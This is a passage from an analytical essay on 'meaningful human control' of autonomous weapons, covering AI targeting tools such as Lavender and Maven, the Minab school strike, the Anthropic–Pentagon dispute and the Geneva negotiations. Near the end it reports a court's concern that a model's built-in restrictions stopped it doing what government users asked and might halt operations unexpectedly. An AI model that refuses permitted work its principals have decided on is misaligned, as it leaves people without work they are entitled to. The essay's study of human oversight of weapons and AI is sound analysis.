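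In *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, international law lecturer Masoud Zamani points out that Article 36's original paper used the phrase ambiguously, first for a commitment that the British government should spell out and then, on the next page, for the line between permitted and forbidden weapons. Armed forces do not use it as a technical term, and governments disagree about whether it covers only the selection and attack of targets or everything from design onwards. Zamani asks whether the standard would forbid software that plans whole operations in place of human staff, or whether an off switch would be enough.

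He concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for reviewing weapons and writing rules than as a test for use in battle. The United States, which prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also objected that focusing on control obscures the real difficulties.

UNIDIR had already replied in 2014 that humanitarian law contains other terms its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and that states apply them anyway. Courts likewise routinely decide whether a driver took "reasonable" care, although no statute lists everything a reasonable driver does.

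This reply answers only part of the criticism. A standard can be vague about degree and still work, as long as people agree on what it measures. The rule against "excessive" civilian harm sets no number, but people agree that it compares the harm with the military advantage. They do not agree on what "meaningful" control measures. In the radar case, the definitions all apply to the same known facts and still conflict because they measure different things, so more evidence about the strike would not reconcile them. Horowitz and Scharre look at the decision to launch, ICRAC at the ability to react afterwards, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven at whether the whole system responds to the hospital.

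Negotiators who leave "meaningful" undefined cannot count on courts to clarify it, as they have clarified "reasonable" through a great many judgments. Courts rarely rule on individual attacks in war, and engineers have to decide whether to install an abort link years before any judge could comment.

Negotiators could state what people must control and leave only the degree open. Roff and Moyes recommended roughly this. They regarded "meaningful" as a sign that negotiators still had work to do, and suggested requiring sufficient predictability, information, opportunity to intervene and accountability. "Sufficient" is as open as "reasonable", but applying it to specific conditions gives an investigator a definite question, such as whether the commander knew enough about the hospital to allow a two-hour search. The comparison with other legal standards therefore supports listing conditions in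 open terms, but gives little support to the phrase "meaningful human control" on its own.

The definitions differ, but they all agree that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. That agreement is enough to reject some systems, including those in which operators approve targets faster than they can look at them.

### Attempts to refine or replace it

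Experts still disagree about what makes human control meaningful. In *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, Boutin and Woodcock (2024) found the notion relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice. According to *“New” Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, proposed standards range from direct human oversight to control exercised through programming.

One way to refine the phrase is to tie it more closely to responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) discusses Robbins's (2024) analysis of the words "meaningful", "human" and "control", and counts control as meaningful only if it is effective enough to anchor responsibility in people. The radar strike might meet that standard, because there is no doubt about who launched the munition. To protect the patients in the hospital, the standard would also have to cover prevention.

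*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control of a cyber weapon on five weighted criteria: how well the state using the weapon understands it (0.25), how well the state can predict its actions (0.25), how well the state can override it in real time (0.30), how much time the state has to intervene (0.10) and how well the state can audit its decisions afterwards (0.10). The weights are illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published study in which people were asked to weigh these criteria against each other.

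The main problem with adding the scores is that monitoring and control cannot make up for each other, and better weights would not solve this. Suppose a state can override a weapon instantly, has plenty of time and keeps perfect records, but neither understands the weapon nor can predict what it will do. The weapon scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50, half the maximum. Yet the override is nearly useless, since the operators cannot tell when to use it. Multiplying the scores, or setting a minimum for each, would reflect this better.

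*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". It argues that acquiring autonomous systems and then restricting their autonomy to meet a requirement for human control is paradoxical, and that the new term would help ease this tension. The objection has some force against definitions like ICRAC's, which would remove much of the military reason for having an autonomous weapon. But restricting a capable machine is not paradoxical in itself. A captain who blocks a gun from firing into the sector where friendly helicopters fly still benefits from its ability to react faster than the crew. Under either term, a commander would still have to decide how large an area a munition may search and whether anyone must be able to stop it.

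## When software proposes the target and a person approves it

Armies have prepared thousands of strikes using *decision-support systems*, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. An officer who approves targets from the software's list may have little more control than a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, even if the weapon is an ordinary bomb.

### From raw data to a ranked list

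The software gathers data from many sources, such as satellite pictures, intercepted calls and old intelligence databases, and links the records that seem to concern the same person or place. Engineers give it examples of known targets, and it learns what those targets have in common. It then scores other people or places by how closely they resemble the examples. Those scoring above a cut-off go on a list. The software may sort the list by military priority and add a location and a suggested weapon to each entry, and the officer sees only the finished entry.

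The cut-off matters a great deal when most of the people scored are civilians. Suppose a hypothetical city has a million people, 20,000 of them fighters. With a high cut-off, the software marks 15,000 fighters and wrongly marks 0.2% of the 980,000 civilians, or 1,960 people, so about 12% of the list is wrong. If an officer lowers the cut-off to catch 3,000 more fighters, and the share of civilians wrongly marked rises to 1%, the list also gains 7,840 civilians, and more than a third of it is now wrong. Lowering the cut-off is a decision about the use of force that affects more people than any single approval, though the officer may not see it that way.

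The usual classification of weapons leaves all this out, because it depends on who selects the target, and formally a person does. If a pilot drops an unguided bomb on a house that software proposed and an officer approved, the bomb is classed as having no autonomy. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer approved is at most semi-autonomous. Sharkey's scale of human supervision covers the whole process and would put both strikes at level 3 (a person approves a target that software selected), a level that Sharkey rejects.

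### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza from the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published in April 2024 with the news site Local Call. According to Progressive Hub, its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The article did not name them, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account.

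By that account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data including their social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its training examples included some civil defence workers, which could have raised the scores of civilians who behaved similarly. At one point the list contained as many as 37,000 people.

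The army did not require officers to check why the software had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). One source said the staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army allegedly knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

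If 10% of the names were wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Being on the list did not always lead to a strike, so this figure is not a death toll. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking that each target was male would remove any women listed by mistake but none of the civilian men.

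Other software reportedly helped the army decide where and when to strike. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings instead of people and produced targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. Striking them then greatly increased the danger to bystanders, and an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man has not weighed that danger.

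Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* reports that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. The army said that the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviewed targets carefully before each strike, according to *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, Sumability's summary of CNN's reporting.

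The denial and the claim of careful review contradict the officers' account. The claim that the output was advisory is consistent with it, because people may routinely follow a list that the rules let them reject if they lack both the time and the information to disagree with it. Outsiders would need the army's records of review times and rejected targets to know which account is closer to the truth.

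### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Newsweek reported that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that people had approved the targets (Particle News).

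A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If three of the 20 (an analyst, a lawyer and a commander) had to review each target, each of them would have less than ten minutes.

The number of reviewers here is invented, and the calculation cannot show how long anyone actually spent. Staff may have examined many of the targets months before the war. They may also have spent time rejecting hundreds of other proposals, leaving less for the ones they approved. The calculation also cannot show whether the time was useful. In 29 minutes a reviewer can learn a lot about a building from a fresh satellite picture, but one who has only the database entry that the software used will probably repeat any mistake the software made.

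### The school in Minab

One strike that day hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children (Egypt Independent). The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets (Just Security).

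The school building had once belonged to the naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's preliminary findings were that officers at U.S. Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Later reports suggest why the data was never corrected. An analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Officials involved in an unreleased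 Pentagon review also blamed old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan (2026)). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public (2026)).

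Reporters disagree about how much Maven contributed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that planners would have selected the base in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

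These statements could all be true, except that Bloomberg and Semafor differ on how the site became a target. Software that works as designed will still recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval building. Amodei's statement that a person makes the final decision establishes that someone was in the loop, but not whether that person had any reason to doubt the target. If CNN's sources are right, the crucial human decision was to override the software's warning and skip the second verification.

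Lawyers will ask whether officers did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows they did not. The UN mission reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April 2026. An official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so every published explanation depends on leaks and unnamed officials.

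### What makes an approval real

An approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer might have refused. That depends on what the reviewer knew, how much time they had and whether they were free to refuse. A record of past refusals helps outsiders judge whether reviewers use that freedom.

Reviewers need information that is independent of the recommendation. A second officer reading the same database entry adds almost nothing, however senior or careful. At Minab, a recent picture of children in the yard would have been more useful than another approval. An investigator can test whether an approval was a formality by asking whether the reviewer could have seen anything that would have revealed the mistake.

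The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. A minute may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty desert, but establishing who uses a building in a town, and when, can take hours. Under the alleged Lavender procedure, an officer had 20 seconds to decide whether a man was a fighter and whether the harm to people near him would be excessive. The officer could not answer either question in that time without relying on someone else's work.

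Authority to refuse a target, like authority to abort an attack, can be weak in practice, for example if approving a target takes one click but refusing it requires a written explanation to a superior. If a target that nobody has reviewed by the deadline stays on the strike list, the reviewer has only a veto, and the target can be attacked without anyone approving it.

A record of refusals can show that reviewers are missing mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the software's proposals are known to be wrong and reviewers refuse one in a hundred. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and reviewers refuse ten, so they approve at least 90 wrong targets. A high refusal rate proves less, because the cause might be careful reviewers or bad software. To find out which, a force can plant false targets in exercises, just as it can test whether operators abort when they should.

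An officer who approves targets without enough information, time or authority is likely to take the blame for decisions that other people shaped. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

### Could the software improve checking?

There is a good case that software could help reviewers catch mistaken targets. It can compare 1,000 proposed targets with maps of schools and hospitals in seconds, and flag every target whose latest picture is more than a year old. It can also combine records from separate systems. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the entry for the Minab site, a reviewer would have had a reason to stop the strike. According to CNN's sources, the platform did warn that some of its intelligence was old, which suggests that its checks on the age of intelligence were better than those of the officials using it.

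Software could also help reviewers use their time better. Twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours have 480 hours between them. If the software flags 50 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful and reviewers spend half their time on those, each of the 50 gets nearly five hours. The other 950 get about 15 minutes each, instead of the 29 they would get if the time were divided equally. This helps only if most of the mistakes are among the 50. If a record is missing, the software might fail to flag a school, and reviewers would have less time to notice the mistake.

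There is little public evidence on accuracy. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts (Air Force Times). AI has improved a lot since then. The figures also measure object recognition, which is a different task from noticing that a record is out of date.

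A more lasting problem is that commanders may not give reviewers the time that software saves. *The Human–Machine Team*, a book whose author was later revealed to head an Israeli intelligence unit, describes people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A commander who sees approval this way will use faster software to strike more targets, and each reviewer may have no more time per target than before.

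Warnings that staff can dismiss are also least reliable on the busiest days, when mistakes are most likely. A platform could instead keep a target off the strike list until somebody records a recent check. Commanders would sometimes need to bypass this for an urgent threat, such as a launcher about to fire, but the platform could require the officer responsible to sign for the exception. The school was on a fixed site that had been in a database for years, so waiting for a new picture would probably have done little harm.

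### A supplier's limits on military use

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can limit how commanders direct it by ruling out certain purposes in their terms of use. In 2026 such limits led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The two sides agree on most of the early facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out.

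American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon let it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

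Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a company must not "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those decisions.

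On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. The war in which Maven reportedly relied on Claude began on 28 February.

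Anthropic's terms limited what the Pentagon could use Claude for but gave the company no control over an attack. According to the court, the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The terms also do not appear to have governed how carefully people approved targets. They prohibited autonomous warfare, so a commander could apparently have used Claude to help draw up a target list and approved each entry in 20 seconds without violating that prohibition.

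Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If that is accurate, Anthropic would have had something close to a veto over those uses. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

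Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law in that case "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforced restrictions on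 how its product was used.

The majority was concerned with both Anthropic's contracts and how it trains Claude. Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but its training shapes every new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). They took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had examined one case of refusals, at a public-health agency, and found that the agency was using the commercial model instead of the government version.

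The concern about training is more serious than the one about contracts because a model can interrupt an operation already under way by refusing a request, whereas a contract cannot. Such an interruption would be a failure of positive control. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The risk is not specific to Anthropic. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

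According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree.

A supplier has a reasonable claim to set some limits, because the people who train a model may know better than its users where it fails. But voters cannot remove a company's managers, and a supplier's rules may disrupt the plans of a force that depends on it alone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Terms of use are also a weak protection against autonomous attacks, since they bind the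 Pentagon only while it uses that supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns.

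## What states require and what they have agreed

Anthropic's terms of use could restrict the Pentagon only as a customer. The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons applies no matter who supplies the software, but its leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Governments have discussed an international text in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they adopted a non-binding one by consensus.

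### The Pentagon's directive

The US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (3000.09) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that people can exercise judgement without steering a weapon by hand because they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The American standard therefore mainly concerns human direction of weapons.

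The directive is more specific about time and area. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a nine-hour search over a wide area could comply if the commander intended it.

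The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from responding to lost communications by selecting targets that no operator has chosen. American designers therefore may not build such a weapon so that an enemy can make its attack autonomous by jamming the link.

In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

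Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles. Weapons that only disrupt equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt.

The exemption for defence would probably cover a Patriot battery near a busy air base as well as a Phalanx far out at sea, although the Patriot is much more likely to encounter friendly aircraft.

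The Pentagon was reviewing the directive in July 2026. Congress requires it to report any change within 30 days and, until 2029, to report yearly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These laws help legislators find out what the Pentagon has decided, but they do not set a minimum level of human judgement.

### Britain, China and Germany

A 2022 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Whether this is stricter than the American position depends largely on the meaning of "fully". If setting limits in advance is enough human involvement, a munition that chooses its own target within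 those limits is not fully autonomous in the British sense.

China's 2022 paper to the Geneva group divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be terminated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

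Many real weapons fall between these two descriptions. One example would be a munition like the Harpy that has no recall link but destroys itself after two hours. China's paper would not class it as unacceptable, because it does not learn and its attack eventually ends, but it would not be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Because the paper does not count such weapons as unacceptable, Chinese diplomats can support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up any that people are likely to build soon. The Pentagon could approve the munition after its two reviews, and Britain could do so if the limits were tight enough.

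A member of the German Bundestag asked its research service when a person's part in an attack amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. The reply, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), discusses criteria including whether people understand the system, can predict what it will do, supervise it and can intervene effectively. The research service finished the paper in November, two months after negotiators in Geneva removed predictability from the international text.

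### How the Geneva text changed

The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, as well as the final report. The chair also circulated his own suggestions in August. On the last day he stopped the clock so that delegates could continue past their deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

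The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the diplomats' term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Three accounts show how the adopted text differs from that draft. In den Bosch summarised the result for diplomats a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analysed the new definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), and Human Rights Watch listed what the negotiators had cut.

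| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts of July to 3 September 2026 | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons covered | Weapons and components that are "functionally integrated" | The 2026 drafts at first kept functional integration | Weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" lethal attacks without human intervention |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | July: human judgement and control, not necessarily constant or direct; August: "control and human judgement" | "Control and human judgement" |
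| Chain of command | A responsible chain, in which a person assesses the law and ethics receive due regard | 3 September: the chain of command gets its own paragraph | Ethical considerations cut |
| Operating limits | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | August: number of engagements removed | Limits not among the cuts Human Rights Watch lists |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the weapon without a person | 3 September: "material" changes | A paragraph on the subject remains |
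| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | People must be able to deactivate the weapon | Not among the cuts Human Rights Watch lists |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Included | Cut |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | August: moved to the end of the text | Cut |

Some of these changes are less important than they look. Others would affect what a commander has to do before and during an attack.

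### Why "control" moved in front of "human judgement"

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, shows that governments read a lot into the new word order of "human judgement and control". Israel was among those that objected to it as a single phrase. Its delegate argued that many readers would take it to mean that somebody must control the weapon throughout its operation. Israel wanted design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon to count as well.

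Pakistan disliked the chair's version because "human" now described only judgement and not control. Its delegate said a government might argue that a machine could control itself. Greece accepted the change because the next sentence made clear that people exercise the control. Britain supported it because, in its view, human mechanisms are only part of the controls a force may need. For Britain, the essential point is that people keep the judgement and then carry it out through control measures.

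The condition that followed mattered more than the word order. Under the August wording, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack would comply with the law, given its anticipated effects. Pakistan warned that this might let the determination replace control. A commander who judged in good faith that an attack would be lawful could satisfy the paragraph even if he had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

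In the strike on a mobile radar near a hospital, the commander sends a munition that nobody can recall and honestly expects the radar to stay in its field. That determination might be enough under the August wording. Norway proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgements, including when changing circumstances require a reassessment. The munition would fail that test because nobody could act on a new judgement if the radar moved.

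Singapore objected to a similar proposal from Ireland. Singapore's delegate said that people have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile and cannot intervene meaningfully, so a duty to give effect to judgements throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that its wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement when the law requires one.

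This reply is convincing for missile defence, where the law does not require a reassessment that nobody could make in time. By the same reasoning, a loitering munition is different, because it can leave time to reassess. The radar in the example takes forty minutes to reappear, which is plenty of time for a person with a working link to notice the hospital and abort the attack.

The ICRC took a position between these views. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. In the delegate's view, the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This position could allow weapons that nobody can recall, if the limits set beforehand are tight enough.

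In den Bosch writes that the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and that it specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch reports that the negotiators narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The difference between these accounts could matter, because Norway understood the chair's phrase to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

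Reversing the words has changed little by itself. The requirement that people make the legal judgement still protects human direction. But a government that dislikes monitoring and late intervention can now argue more easily that it has done what is required once it has set the limits and activated the weapon.

### Limits, mission changes and stopping the weapon

The December draft mentioned the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. The chair removed this reference in August, and Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it. Even so, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference restored because it gave commanders a concrete instruction. Norway's delegate said that requiring a person to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of engagements was a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent.

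They had good reason to insist, because a cap on the number of strikes limits the damage when one software error affects many similar objects. A planner told only to limit the "scale" of an operation might reduce its area and duration without considering the number of strikes.

Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel called them practical tools for some situations and wanted the text to say that they "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. The ICRC considered them the minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. The chair's wording did not specify whether they were mandatory or optional, which Norway called "quite clever". This helped the delegates to agree, but a commander cannot tell from the wording whether a timer, for example, is required.

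Under the December text, a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, through machine learning or otherwise, without human involvement. Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. It argued that software may lawfully adapt within preset limits without anyone approving each change.

Israel's version would have weakened human direction considerably. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search one valley for missile launchers, and it finds none. The December wording would not allow the munition to search the next valley on its own. Israel's wording would allow this if the munition's software predicted that any resulting attack would be lawful, even though the commander might have had political or military reasons for leaving that valley alone.

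The adopted report kept a paragraph on mission changes. According to the UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a person has already authorised. Autonomous navigation is easy to accept because a drone that flies around a storm is still carrying out the same order. Self-protection is more worrying if it includes firing at whatever threatens the drone, because the drone may then attack something its commander never considered.

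Under the December draft's paragraph on deactivation, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition with a two-hour timer and no radio receiver would meet this requirement, so the draft did not guarantee that anyone could stop an attack already under way.

### What the negotiators cut

The December draft required states to ensure due regard for ethical considerations as part of a responsible chain of command. Israel argued that this mixed too many ideas in one paragraph, and the final report does not mention ethics. A commander who follows the adopted text has to ask whether an attack is lawful, but not whether a machine should be selecting people to kill. This is a serious loss for those who argue from human dignity, because they object to such attacks even when they are lawful.

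The four technical qualities (predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability) were missing in December, returned in the 2026 drafts and disappeared again at the end. Pakistan had called them the link between human judgement and accountability. According to the United Nations record, its delegate argued that without traceability and explainability, nobody could investigate an attack effectively or establish who was responsible for it. Russia wanted the terms defined before it would accept them.

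In their place, the adopted text requires that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September, when explaining a similar change elsewhere in the draft, that nobody can ensure that people understand something, only that they are able to. He was right, but the new wording requires less of an armed force. An engineer may be able to explain a weapon's behaviour after a week of analysis, but that will not help an operator who has twenty seconds to notice that something is wrong. These cuts therefore weakened monitoring more than the other two functions.

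The cut hardly changes what American engineers must do, because the Pentagon's directive already calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Governments with no such policy would have gained more from an international standard.

The negotiators also removed the references to design and development. Russia had argued that the relevant paragraph repeated the one on legal reviews. But if designers leave out an abort link, a commander cannot add one during an attack. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions.

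On 3 September, the chair had already deleted a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and the chair suggested that the subject could return in later negotiations.

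### Which weapons the adopted definition covers

The definition in the adopted report is based on whether a system is *capable* of selecting and engaging a target with lethal results without intervention by its operator. The chair put on record that the system's intended purpose and main function are irrelevant. Defining systems by capability would make some disputes easier to settle. For example, investigators could not tell from a Kargu-2 drone whether its users had let it choose its own targets in Libya, but they might be able to establish whether it had a mode for doing so.

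The definition's reference to loss of life does not necessarily exclude munitions designed to destroy equipment. One designed to destroy radars, for example, can also kill the people operating them. The chair explained that any system with the described capability belongs in the category when a force uses it. His separate distinction between a specific group of targets and a class of targets still limits the category, because people may have chosen the specific group themselves.

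Sari is more concerned about the words "operating together". The earlier drafts required functional integration, which linked a component to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new words meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because sensors, software and launchers in a military network may work together loosely and in changing combinations. A camera could find the target today and a satellite tomorrow, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

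A wide definition has the advantage of including the software that finds and ranks targets, which a definition limited to the missile would leave out. Much of the human decision in an attack may depend on that software. But if every sensor that might contribute to an attack counts as part of the weapon, governments may have to apply rules meant for weapons to a vast amount of ordinary equipment. Sari points out that these rules could require legal reviews, and finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended that.

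### Why governments disagree about new rules

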